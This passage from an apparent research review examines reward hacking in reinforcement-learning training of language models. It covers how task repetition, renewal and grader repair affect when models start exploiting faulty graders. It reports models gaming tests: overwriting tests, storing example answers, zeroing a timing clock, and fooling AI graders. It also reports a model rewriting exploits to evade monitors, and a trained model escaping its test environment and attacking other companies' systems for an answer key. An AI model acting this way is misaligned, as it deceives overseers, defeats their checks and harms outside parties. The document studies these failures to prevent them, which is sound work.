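2. Draw problems in the order that the planned run would use, and sample imaginary rollouts from the probabilities.
3. Compare the rewards within each group, as GRPO does.
4. Adjust the probabilities for all problems, including those outside the current batch, and go back to step 2.

The last step represents the spread of a trick from one problem to another. SimHack uses a few real runs to estimate how large these adjustments should be. It then simulates the planned run 100 times to get a range of onset steps, again with the threshold at half of the rollouts.

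SimHack adjusts the log odds of an exploit rather than its probability, which helps to explain why exploitation seems to appear suddenly. Suppose that training raises the log odds by the same amount at every step. They must rise by 7.0 for the exploit to go from 0.09% of rollouts to 50%, and 4.1 of that rise happens while the exploit is still rare, at under 5% of rollouts. If the exploit reached 50% at step 90, it would have reached 5% at about step 52, before the end of the first pass.

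The team fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the median onset in eight training setups for a four-billion-parameter model. The predictions were off by 11.3% on average. Two sets of five real runs of the same setup differed by more than twice as much on average. That difference varied with the order of the problems, from 8.8% when the easiest came first to 44.5% when those most prone to exploitation came last.

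One of the eight setups, which used a lower learning rate, makes both averages misleadingly low because its value for each is exactly zero. Runs that never reach the threshold count as having their onset at the final step, so probably neither the real nor the simulated runs in this setup reached it. Without this setup, SimHack's average error is 12.9%, and the average difference between sets of real runs is 26.9%.

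The order of the problems strongly affected when exploitation began. Starting with the easiest ones tended to make it begin earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest that the hard problems then come together late in training, when few correct rollouts compete with the exploit, which agrees with Wu and Tang's results. Four orders chosen with SimHack's help delayed the onset by 96.6% on average compared with four standard ones. All these runs used the same problems, so the number of visits per problem cannot by itself determine when exploitation begins.

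Onset also came earlier with more rollouts per problem, partly because a step with 64 rollouts per problem gives the model four times as many chances to find the trick as a step with 16.

The team lists subsets of the problems among the settings of its 325 training runs, but does not report onset by number of problems. SimHack keeps separate values for each problem, so it could simulate a run on, say, 200 of the 992 problems, but it cannot predict what would happen with new ones.

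The data also include a second loophole, which is more comparable to the MBPP experiment. The prompt shows a few example tests, and passing those alone earns full reward. At first, most programs that pass only the examples are honest but wrong, and far fewer store the example answers, but the stored answers eventually dominate training. At the usual 16 problems per step, the longest of these runs visited each of 950 problems about 6.7 times. That is close to the 6.4 visits in the longer MBPP runs, where wrong programs did not become more common. Unlike an honest mistake, which passes the tests of one problem, storing the examples works on all of them. But the prompt also encouraged the exploit by asking for the most minimal code that would pass the examples.

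### Models that hardly learned to exploit the grader

Not every model learns an available loophole. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a set of about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own faulty grader. The group trained Qwen3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and varied the training method, the settings and the mix of exploits. The models learned to use the exploits very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the faulty grader's reward and a secure grader's grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself, and many of the apparent exploits were genuine attempts with mistakes that weak tests had missed.

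EleutherAI suspects that when Qwen3 models learn to exploit graders on some problems, they do not readily do so on others. It fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 of 26 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When prompted to find exploits, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS still exploited the grader in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%.

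Yet Qwen3 4B learned the LeetCode loophole in less than two passes. The number of different exploits may explain the contrast. If 26 kinds are spread evenly over 750 problems, each works on only about 29 of them, so a model that finds one can seldom use it again before the next pass. Such exploits are broader than a quirk of one task but narrower than a loophole in the whole grader. If this is right, repetition should matter more on these problems than on LeetCode. EleutherAI did not test this explanation, however, and changing the mix of exploits did not produce high rates of exploitation either.

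In other experiments, models did not always learn to exploit a fault shared by every task. The survey *Checking the Checkers* describes Countdown-Code, an environment in which models can overwrite the tests for their programs. Only two of eight models learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. When researchers first fine-tuned six models on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained the exploit, two Qwen models began to use it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and the other four used it little or never. In another experiment in the survey, researchers planted eight biases in an AI judge. Models began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. They took longer to exploit the biases that were less closely tied to the task.

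### Variety in the pool

Training on more varied tasks may encourage a trick that works on all of them. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to compare habits that happen to earn reward with reasoning that deliberately aims at reward. A habit may work on only some kinds of task, while reasoning about what the grader rewards can work on all of them. In the toy model, greater variety therefore makes reward-seeking reasoning more likely to win out over the habits, even if it is very rare at the start. The rarer it is, the more varied the tasks must be for this to happen.

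No training experiment has yet tested this prediction by varying the size of the task pool. Such a test would require measuring what makes a trait grow, as well as how common it is. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for this, trait selection decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. In the LeetCode runs, researchers would want to measure the pressure from rewarded exploits on a given problem separately from the pressure from exploits on all the other problems.

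A large set of tasks can also lack variety. The 32,000 sums in the arithmetic experiment were all different, but one way of responding was enough to earn the reward on every one.

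## Replacing old tasks with new ones

New tasks give a model fewer chances to memorise answers or to practise a trick that works on only one task. Developers still reuse tasks, partly because good ones are expensive to make. Cheaper ways to renew a pool include dropping tasks the model has already solved, generating tasks with a program, and altering existing ones, but developers usually score the new tasks with the same grader.

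### What a task costs to make and to use

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, estimated how many tasks larger training runs would need. They put DeepSeek-R1's pool at about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person six years at five minutes each. (The figures in DeepSeek's own paper imply a smaller pool for R1-Zero, about 208,000 questions.) A run with a thousand times as much computation would need tasks that take a person about 6,000 years, assuming the same number of passes and rollouts. Doubling the passes would halve the number of tasks needed.

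The three founded Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. In August 2025, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argued that laboratories should pay more for each task because training on it costs so much:

compute cost per run = tokens per rollout × price per token × rollouts

Mechanize estimated that the compute for training on one task would cost $480 per run, based on 64 rollouts of 500,000 tokens each and the $15 per million tokens that customers paid for the model Grok 4. It assumed that five research and production runs would use each task, which brings the total to $2,400. Spending only $100 on the task itself would then risk wasting the compute, so Mechanize expected laboratories soon to pay a few thousand dollars per task. Mechanize would profit if they did. The 500,000 tokens were also a forecast for the following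 year. With the 100,000 tokens per rollout that Mechanize was seeing at the time, the cost is $96 per run and $480 over five runs.

If five runs each train their own model from the same starting point, a task can be used five times in this sense without any model training on it twice.

Several interviewees told Barber and Denain that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 to make, and that $20,000 was possible but rare. Some tasks share the cost of an environment. For example, a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and can support hundreds of tasks.

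The following table reworks the sum for a task that costs $1,000 to make, with 64 rollouts per visit. The middle column uses Mechanize's other assumptions. The last column assumes shorter rollouts and a price of $5 per million tokens, since a developer's own costs are probably lower than what its customers pay. Each figure is the compute for one visit plus that visit's share of the $1,000:

| Visits per task | 500,000 tokens at $15 per million | 100,000 tokens at $5 per million |
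|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,480 | $1,032 |
| 5 | $680 | $232 |
| 25 | $520 | $72 |

Using a task 25 times lowers the cost per visit by 93% when rollouts are cheap but by only 65% when they are expensive, and most of that 65% comes from the first five visits. If rollouts keep getting longer, the financial reason for heavy repetition will weaken, unless tasks become more expensive at the same rate, as Mechanize predicted.

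### Dropping solved tasks

The simplest way to change a pool is to remove tasks that no longer teach the model anything. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. *P1-VL* (2026), which describes models for physics olympiad problems, applies the same threshold before training, using another model's success rate over 72 attempts per problem.

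*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a training recipe from Nvidia, updates the pool after every pass by removing problems that were too easy (all rollouts succeeded) or too hard (all failed). Each removed hard problem then has a 10% chance of returning, because the model may now be able to solve it, and each easy one has a 1% chance, in case the model has forgotten how. About 90% of the training samples then provide a useful signal. This takes fewer rollouts than *DAPO*'s filtering of every batch.

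A handful of rollouts is a poor basis for deciding which problems to drop. With eight rollouts per problem, a model that succeeds 95% of the time has a 66% chance of passing all eight, and one that succeeds 10% of the time has a 43% chance of failing all eight. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with a small Qwen model on 1,023 mathematics problems. An earlier study's rule had excluded 218 of them because they produced no reward in training. Given 128 new attempts at each, the model solved 116 of the 218 at least once.

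They also checked how consistently repeated measurements identify the same hard problems, those with a success rate of 10% or less. With 8 to 16 rollouts per problem, the overlap between the lists from two measurements (the number of problems on both lists divided by the number on at least one) was only 0.63 to 0.73. They estimate that an overlap of 0.90 would require 242 rollouts per problem.

If a developer drops only the solved tasks, broken ones make up a growing share of the rest. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks have a wrong answer key or impossible instructions. Once the model has solved 800 of the others, the broken tasks are a quarter of what remains. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) therefore removes both the tasks a weak model almost always solves and those a strong model never solves, which are often ambiguous or wrongly labelled.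 This also discards some tasks that are merely hard. One founder told Barber and Denain that when a task has no successes, a person needs to solve it without seeing the answer to show that it is possible.

A broken task is harmless under GRPO until a rollout exploits the grader and, as the only success in its group, gets the full advantage. *P1-VL* warns that training on malformed questions can lead to reward hacking. Dropping solved tasks limits this, because the filter removes a task once every rollout passes, even if they all pass by exploiting the grader.

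Easy tasks may also protect against exploitation. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that models trained on an easier set of programming tasks began to exploit the grader more slowly and ended up doing so less often. They doubled the training from 400 to 800 steps to check whether exploitation was only delayed, and the rate hardly changed. They compared fixed sets of tasks and did not drop any during training, but their result suggests that a filter that removes easy tasks could make exploitation more common. This fits the finding by Deng and colleagues that exploitation tends to begin sooner when the easiest problems come first.

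### Generated tasks that become harder

A program can generate new tasks at almost no cost if it can also check the answers. *RLVE* uses 400 hand-built generators, each with its own grader and an adjustable difficulty level. In the sorting generator, level 0 gives a list of about three numbers and level 20 a list of about 20. The system adjusts the levels as follows:

1. Start every generator with a range that contains only level 0.
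2. For each place in the batch, pick a generator at random, pick a level at random from its current range, and generate a problem.
3. Let the model attempt the problems, score the rollouts and update the model. For problems at the top level of a generator's range, also count the attempts and the correct answers.
4. When a generator has collected as many top-level attempts as eight problems provide, calculate the success rate. If it is at least 90%, add the next level to the range.
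5. If the range now covers more than four levels, drop the lowest.
6. Reset that generator's counts, whether or not its range changed, and go back to step 2.

The difficulty never goes down. If the model gets worse at a level it has passed, the generator keeps its current range.

The main comparison started from ProRL-1.5B-v2, which had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU hours of training on a fixed pool of about 136,000 problems. Training it for another 1,100 GPU hours with the generators raised its average score on six benchmarks by 3.37 points, while continuing on the old pool for 3,600 GPU hours raised it by 0.49 points. But besides supplying fresh problems, the generators added new kinds of problems and adjustable difficulty, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from avoiding repetition.

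A second experiment tested the effect of difficulty alone. Its fixed-range runs also generated new problems throughout, but always from the same levels. When the range covered only levels 0 and 1, the model mastered those levels and training stalled, even though the problems were still new. When the range went up to level 100, few problems were at a useful difficulty. With 256 generators at once, a fixed range of 0 to 20 did consistently worse than the adaptive ranges, whose top levels had reached between 0 and 12 by step 400.

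### Small pools of generated problems

Developers can also generate a small pool once and reuse it. Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Less*, trained Qwen3-4B on 100, 200 or 500 generated problems about counting, graphs or positions on a grid. They sorted the problems by how many of ten existing models could solve them. "Easy" pools contained only problems that at least two thirds of the models solved, and "mixed" pools combined easy, medium and hard ones in equal parts. The table gives accuracy on new problems of all difficulties:

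| Subject and type of pool | Untrained | 100 problems | 200 problems | 500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, easy | 31.3% | 21.9% | 40.0% | 44.2% |
| Counting, mixed | 31.3% | 44.2% | 43.4% | 35.5% |
| Graphs, easy | 29.4% | 33.3% | 32.9% | 36.5% |
| Graphs, mixed | 29.4% | 29.1% | 32.7% | 34.0% |
| Grid, easy | 26.1% | 49.9% | 56.7% | 53.1% |
| Grid, mixed | 26.1% | 56.6% | 54.3% | 55.7% |

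On counting problems, 100 mixed problems worked as well as 500 easy ones, hence the study's claim that mixed pools can be five times as efficient. The advantage did not extend to graph problems. Those in the mixed pools were larger, and the model more often ran out of space before answering.

More problems did not always help, because every run on a given subject had the same number of steps, so each problem in a larger pool was repeated fewer times. If the reported batch sizes are numbers of problems, each counting problem came up about 24 times in the pool of 100 and five times in the pool of 500. With 500 mixed counting problems, the reward on validation problems was still rising when training ended.

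The run on 100 easy counting problems collapsed. Its validation reward fell from 0.89 at step 150 to 0.59 by step 300, while its gradients grew to more than 850 times their usual size. Repetition alone cannot explain this, since the model saw the 100 mixed problems just as often and trained stably on them. Chance may have played a part, because Bauer and colleagues ran each configuration only once. Mixed pools also differed from easy ones in other ways, such as the number of steps per problem and the types of question, so difficulty may not explain their better results. The study did not compare the small pools with an endless supply of problems from the same generators, which would have shown the effect of repetition directly.

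### Altering existing tasks

Many subjects have no program that can generate good problems, but a model can rewrite existing ones. In *Beyond Pass@1* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the model being trained does the rewriting. When it solves a problem only occasionally, it is given one of its own correct solutions and has to write a new problem with the same answer. It then attempts the new problem, and the grader checks its attempts against the original answer.

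They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 17,000 DAPO problems, with and without rewriting. For a fair comparison, they extended one run without rewriting until it had used as many problem-solution pairs as the run with rewriting. Average single-try accuracy on six difficult benchmarks was 24.6% for the extended run and 27.9% with rewriting. The share of problems solved at least once in 32 tries was 46.3% for the extended run and 53.1% with rewriting. Rewriting did worse on the harder half of one olympiad benchmark, where single-try accuracy was 2.7%, compared with 4.1% for the extended run.

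Rewriting problems also strengthened the model's tendency to give integer answers, which came from the DAPO pool, where every answer is an integer. The model trained with rewritten problems scored 75.6% on MATH500, where answers take many forms, compared with 87.0% after ordinary training. Adding 8,000 problems with other kinds of answers raised the score to 88.6%.

Rewording a problem does not change its answer, so a model that recognizes the problem can still give the answer it memorized. Changing the numbers in the problem would prevent this, but someone would then have to work out the new answer.

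The method also introduced a new grader, which had its own flaw. At first, it rewarded the model for writing a problem if any of the model's attempts to solve it reached the original answer, so the model learned to put excessive hints, or even the answer itself, in the problems. Liang and colleagues then rewarded only problems that the model solved sometimes, but not too often.

*EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes the surroundings in tasks where an agent acts step by step, and keeps the original grader. In one household task, the agent has to put a clean mug on a desk. The system can hide the mug in a drawer, shorten the description of the room, or add a second chore. A language model reviews five attempts at the original task, looks for weaknesses and proposes changes. It keeps a change only if five new attempts show that the task is still solvable and has become more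 useful for training.

Huang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on either the original or the altered tasks. On household tasks with familiar arrangements of objects, the model succeeded 87.9% of the time after training on altered tasks and 81.4% after training on the originals. With unfamiliar arrangements, the figures were 88.8% and 89.6%. On a simulated shopping site, they were 67.4% and 66.0%. The altered tasks thus helped mainly in situations close to the training tasks, though the runs used a single random seed.

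### Loopholes that survive renewal

New tasks from the same generator all use the same grader. For example, one *RLVE* generator produces permutation-counting problems, and its grader gives partial credit for near misses. The grader divides the smaller of the correct and given answers by the larger, then raises the result to the tenth power, so an answer that is 5% too low earns about 0.6 of the full reward. A model that learned to estimate the count could collect partial credit on every new problem. The exact answer still earns more, whereas the grader in the arithmetic experiment gave full reward for near misses.

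Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied how the spread of a grader's fault depends on how many problems share it. They trained a very small network on 64 multiplication problems with a grader that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. In some runs every problem had its own accepted wrong answer, and in others all 64 shared the same one. The grader made the same number of errors in both cases.

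Before training, about 13% of the network's rewarded answers were wrong. After training, 2.5% were wrong when each wrong answer earned reward on only one problem, and 16% were wrong when the same wrong answer earned reward on every problem. The 16% is an average over ten runs that varied widely, with a median of 11%. Tripling the learning rate made the shared wrong answer spread in all ten runs, while wrong answers rewarded on a single problem still declined. At even higher rates, the single-problem wrong answers also spread, and accuracy collapsed.

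The problems affect each other because one network answers them all. Each problem that accepts a wrong answer makes the network more likely to give it elsewhere, and each problem that rejects it makes this less likely. When Li and colleagues gave every problem its own separate copy of the model, the number of problems that shared a wrong answer no longer mattered. In a simplified version of their theory, a wrong answer gains on the right one roughly when

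share of problems that accept it > share of all attempts that earn reward

New tasks would therefore help suppress a quirk that works on only one task, but not a loophole in the shared grader that works on all of them. The formula also suggests another risk of dropping solved tasks. The model succeeds less often on the remaining tasks, so a wrong answer can spread by working on fewer of them. Li and colleagues did not test this, because their network trained on the same 64 problems at every step.

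Replacing tasks could give the model fewer chances to exploit quirks of single tasks after finding them. In the made-up run from the first section, with 640 tasks and 100 visits to each, the model makes about 19,800 visits to tasks whose quirk it has already found. Replacing each task after ten visits would reduce this to about 2,200, but would require 6,400 tasks. At $1,000 per task, the cost would rise from $640,000 to $6.4 million.

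No published study appears to have varied how quickly a task pool is renewed and measured when the model starts exploiting the grader. Kenton and colleagues changed the size of the pool, and Deng and colleagues changed the order of problems. Liang and colleagues came closest when they replaced a set of reworded problems at step 300. The model's outputs had been growing more uniform and then became more varied again, but the team did not measure exploitation.

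The calculation above gives the same result for a fixed pool of 6,400 tasks as for a small pool whose tasks are replaced after ten visits each, but real training might not. In the small pool, a task's ten visits come close together, so the model can reuse what it learned about a quirk before updates from other tasks weaken that learning. In the large pool, thousands of visits to other tasks come between one visit to a task and the next.

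## Repairing graders before and during training

Developers can change what earns reward instead of replacing tasks. Before training, they only have to find the grader's faults, but during training they also have to deal with what the model has already learned.

### How common grading faults are

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had Claude Sonnet 4 write deliberately wrong solutions to software tasks, then ran each task's tests on them. At least one wrong solution passed on 14 of 49 tasks (about 29%) from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, and on 4 of 16 tasks (25%) from the training collection R2E-Gym. The samples are small, so four out of 16 is compatible with a true rate of about 10% to 50%. The 49 tasks also come from only two of the benchmark's 12 software projects. The rates depend, too, on how hard the model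 tries to fool the tests. Wrong solutions passed on nine SWE-bench tasks in the first round of attempts, and on another five in two more rounds that used the failures from the first.

Among 134 models submitted to the benchmark, success rates were 14 points higher on the breakable tasks than on others of similar difficulty. This suggests that models benefit from the weak tests. But Rajan compared all 134 on the same 49 tasks, so a few unusually easy tasks could explain much of the difference.

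In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models to cheat on 1,968 tasks in which an agent works at a command line. The models found exploits for 323 tasks (16%) without seeing the graders. A follow-up by Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, gives this figure as 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%). Both papers report 3,632 successful exploits, so they probably count overlapping tasks differently.

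Many tasks had several unrelated faults, so blocking one exploit would not block the others. For example, one task asked the agent to set up a virtual screen with three resolutions. Models passed it by installing empty packages with the right names, by starting a dummy process, or by replacing the program that reports the resolutions with a script that prints the required ones.

Graders also reject correct work. Zhang and colleagues audited 2,001 software tasks from the SWE-Gym collection and found that 55% had a test that rejected a reasonable fix. One task was to add a warning message, with no wording specified, but the hidden test required the exact sentence from the original project. In one group of eight rollouts, all added a warning, but only the two that reproduced the sentence earned the reward, so GRPO reinforced that wording.

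### Changes that nobody asked for

An agent can complete a task and also make changes the task didn't ask for. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) added one unrequested change to each of several correct solutions, confirmed the change in the stored data, and ran the grader.

AppWorld simulates everyday apps. In one task, the agent has to send payment requests to three coworkers who owe money for a dinner. The agent can send the same request twice and still pass, because the tests match requests to coworkers but never count them. Abrich repeated the last action in 48 tasks built from 16 templates. The repeat changed the data in five templates, and the agent still passed in two of those (six tasks).

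WorkArena's tasks use office software in a browser. Its grader passed all 36 valid runs in which the agent also filled in a form field that the task didn't mention. The page records such changes, but submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the record. When the grader ran after every step, it caught extra fields filled in first, but not text fields filled in last. Abrich designed the changes after reading the graders' code, so the counts don't show how common such faults are.

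These faults create little incentive to send duplicate payment requests, because a run with a duplicate earns the same reward as a correct run. Training would neither encourage nor discourage duplicates, though the model might still send them for other reasons, such as retrying after an unclear response. In 29 of 249 older AppWorld runs that created payment requests, the agent repeated one, though all 29 failed the tests. With one added check per template that counts the new records, the tests rejected all six duplicates and still accepted the six correct runs. Abrich did not train a model with either version of the tests.

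### Automated searches for faults

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies fuzzing, a method of testing software with large numbers of awkward inputs, to graders. A program starts from tasks with known answers and generates responses that might mislead a grader. For mathematics, it writes contradictory or unmarked answers. For tool calls, in which a model sends instructions to other software, it uses wrong tool names or values. For code, it writes programs that store the visible tests' answers or print the expected output instead of returning it.

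A deliberately buggy grader and a strict one then score each response. Suppose the task is 17 + 25 and the response mentions 42 but gives 40 as its final answer. A grader that takes the first number accepts the response, while one that reads only the marked final answer rejects it. Each disagreement of this kind points to a possible fault. Ray also added the strict grader's checks one at a time:

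| Type of task | Wrong responses accepted by the buggy grader | Check that helped most | Accepted by the strict grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 83% | Require a marked final answer (83% to 23%) | 0% |
| Tool calls | 87% | Check the values sent to the tool (75% to 37%) | 0% |
| Code | 56% | Ignore printed output (55% to 26%) | 0% |

Ray planted the bugs and generated responses to trigger them, so the high rates do not describe graders in actual use. The zeros apply only to those generated responses. In a test of existing software, the answer checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses, all of which mentioned the correct value without marking it as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 responses in the full test, compared with 90 for math-verify.

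Ray used a simple simulation instead of training a language model. In it, a search program chose among response templates by their reward. With the buggy mathematics grader, the average reward reached 0.97 while only 15% of responses were correct.

Fuzzing finds only the kinds of fault that its designer thought of. Zhong and colleagues instead use language models in a loop:

1. A "hacker" model tries to pass the grader without doing the task.
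2. If it succeeds, a "fixer" model changes the grader to block the exploit.
3. A "solver" model attempts the task honestly, and the system keeps the change only if the solver passes.
4. The hacker attacks the repaired grader, and the loop continues until it finds no more exploits or reaches a limit.

Zeng and colleagues tested an improved version on 102 command-line tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna repaired the graders, and the stronger Claude Opus 5 then attacked them:

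| Grader | Honest attempts that passed | Successful attacks without the grader's code | Successful attacks with the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Moved out of the agent's reach | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| Also repaired once, with checks on honest solutions | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| Also repaired once, without those checks | 83.0% | 18.6% | 72.5% |
| Also attacked and repaired repeatedly, with checks | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

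For the single repairs, the fixer worked from up to 15 exploits of the same grader. Attacking the grader again after each repair exposed more faults and led to better protection. Even then, most attacks succeeded when the attacker could read the grader's code. A model in training usually can't read that code, but it may make hundreds of attempts at a task and learn from each success.

When tasks share a grader, one repair can protect all of them. KernelBench tasks ask for fast programs for graphics chips, and the same code times every program. An agent can make the clock always return zero, which makes any program look infinitely fast. Zhong and colleagues let fixers share repairs across 100 of these tasks. Every line of the first task's final grader came from work on other tasks, and the success rate of publicly known exploits fell from 62% to 0%. Flaws specific to one task still need their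 own repairs.

Repairs can introduce new faults. Rajan had a model write 105 extra tests for 11 weak tasks, and the known correct solution failed 65 of them. One test required a function to decode HTML symbols, although the function's purpose is to encode them. A second model, which read the tests without running them, judged 10 of the 11 tasks repaired. When Rajan discarded the tests that the correct solution failed, only three tasks still counted as repaired. Having the model write replacement tests raised this to nine. If new tests aren't checked against a correct solution, a bad one could leave an exploit as the only way to earn reward on a task.

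### Training on audited tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested whether an audit improves training. They trained the same model on either 512 original tasks or 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty, with three runs on each set. Scores on two benchmarks were 2.4 and 2.7 points higher with the audited tasks, although the scores of individual runs overlapped. The two sets differed mostly because the audit had removed and replaced flawed tasks, as only 42 of the audited tasks had a repaired description.

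Dropping the tasks that the model never solved did not bring the same gain. About 74% of those tasks had a test that rejected correct fixes, but these flawed tasks did little harm because all the rollouts in a group nearly always failed, which left no gradient. They supplied only 0.9% of the groups with any gradient, while flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved supplied 19.5%. A filter based on success rates keeps the tasks that are sometimes solved.

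By contrast, strengthening the tests to catch more wrong solutions made no clear difference to scores in these runs or in the MBPP runs of *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), though each task came up only a few times in both sets of runs.

### Closing exploits during a run

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, kept training a model while closing each exploit it found. Their 72 tasks simulated systems of rules, such as drug patents and airline fares, and none involved programming. In the airline task, the model plans a trip for a traveller who earns a point for every dollar saved and 50 points for arriving. One loophole is to book a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and get off at the stopover.

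At each iteration, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model reads the rules, the scoring and any amendments, and writes a group of plans. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translates the plans into actions and calculates their results. Plans that violate an amendment get no reward. The others get more reward the higher they rank in the group, plus a bonus for beating the best score so far. The system then writes an amendment against each successful exploit and adds it to the rules for the next iteration.

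For 32 of the systems, Liu and colleagues started from real regulations and removed amendments that had closed known loopholes. The model rediscovered 61% of these loopholes when it was trained, and 43% when it was instead prompted repeatedly with the growing list of amendments, without changes to its weights. In five systems, the team extended training from 10 iterations to 100. The best scores mostly came early, but the model kept finding loopholes until the end. Many later plans used an old trick in a form that complied with the wording of the amendments, which had often banned one version of the trick but not the underlying mechanism.

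The design pushes the model towards new exploits, because old ones earn nothing and record scores earn a bonus. Rules in ordinary language may also leave more gaps than a test suite. An AI judge decided which plans matched known loopholes. The experiment shows that closing exploits one at a time can fail to end exploitation, but this may not hold for program tests.

Incomplete repairs can delay exploitation if the remaining exploits are rarer. Suppose a task has three exploits, which appear in one of every 100, 1,000 and 10,000 rollouts. With eight rollouts per visit to the task, they would first appear after about 13, 125 and 1,250 visits on average. Removing the two most common would greatly delay the next discovery, unless training had already made the model better at finding exploits.

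### Changing the tests between visits

A developer could also change the tests every time a task comes up, for example by drawing new inputs and using a known correct program to calculate the expected outputs. A wrong program would then pass only some of the time. The program that calls every odd number prime always passes its four fixed tests, but it would pass only about 29% of the time if the tests used four different numbers drawn at random from 2 to 100, and about 4% of the time if they used ten.

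Under GRPO, the benefit of random tests depends on whether the model also writes correct programs. A group might contain three correct programs, two that treat all odd numbers as prime, and three that always fail. The fixed tests give each odd-number program an advantage of +0.77 on every visit. If the grader instead draws four random numbers on each visit and tests the whole group on them, each odd-number program gets +0.77 on 29% of visits and −0.77 on the rest. The average is about −0.32, so training would discourage the trick.

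If the other six programs all fail, the two odd-number programs get +1.73 each when they pass. When they fail too, all eight rewards are zero and there is no gradient. Their average is about +0.50, so changing the tests would slow the learning of the trick but not reverse it. It also wouldn't stop a program that replaces the tests, which could replace the new ones too.

No published experiment appears to have compared tests that change during training with fixed ones. The closest evidence comes from Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic graders, where models did not exploit a planted word that earned the reward only half the time.

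*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses changing tests for evaluation. Its system reads each passing solution, writes tests for requirements the solution may violate, and keeps only tests that the correct solution passes. Of 4,487 passing solutions from leading models, 34.4% violated a requirement. On three of the five benchmarks, a cheaper version wrote tests for a sample of solutions and reused them on other solutions to the same task. It caught 72% as many violations as the full system at 15% of the cost. That would make fresh tests more affordable in training, where a model also makes many attempts at each task.

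### What the model keeps after a repair

Repairing a grader stops it from rewarding an exploit, but the model has still learned the exploit. Suppose that after the repair, six of eight rollouts still use the exploit, one fails without using it, and one solves the task. The success gets an advantage of +2.65, and each exploit gets −0.38. If no rollout succeeds, all the rewards are zero and training doesn't discourage the exploit. Repairs therefore work most slowly on tasks that the model can't solve, which are also the tasks where exploits had the largest advantage.

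A repair affects the model only if the repaired grader scores its later attempts. If a run visits each task once, repairing a grader used only for a completed task has no effect on the model, but repairing a shared grader affects all later tasks that use it. Repeated visits can therefore be useful, because the repaired grader can penalize a trick the model learned on an earlier visit.

Developers can also roll the run back to an earlier saved version of the model. This discards any legitimate progress made since then, and the saved version may already use the exploit occasionally. In the earlier calculation for the LeetCode loophole, 5% of rollouts used the exploit at step 52. If developers restarted from that step without repairing the grader, 50% of rollouts would use it again within about 38 steps.

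### Anthropic's rollback and overhaul

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview in February. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic believes the model picked up the habit on tasks that did mention one. The model also exploited a reward for honesty by adding large numbers of disclaimers. Anthropic returned to a version from before the model had learned this behaviour and changed the training environments to prevent it from recurring.

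In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. It says it did so mainly because teams were producing environments faster than automated checks and human reviewers could vet them, and because some runs had accidentally trained on the model's private reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its thoughts. Anthropic traced that error to several misconfigurations in software that had become disorganized. During the freeze, it rebuilt the software and the review process, and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as exploitable rewards and broken tasks. It also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer. Anthropic does not report how often the model repeated each task, so the role of repetition is unknown.

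Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 7, 2026) reports that the reasoning error affected about 8% of training episodes. In a test, the company's monitors reliably detected about 90% of realistic exploits. The exploits they missed included stating a wrong answer confidently enough to convince an AI grader, and doing only the part of a task that the grader checks. Anthropic does not train its models to avoid detection by these monitors. When Mythos Preview could rewrite detected exploits up to 50 times and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of them fell below the threshold for a severe warning.

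After early versions of Mythos Preview took risky actions to get around obstacles, the company also added training tasks that provoke such actions and penalize them. These tasks give no reward for finishing the work, so the model has no incentive to take the same actions less visibly.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) studied what a model learns when nobody repairs the graders. They trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments with known exploits. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems to obtain an answer key. The model from before this training never did so.

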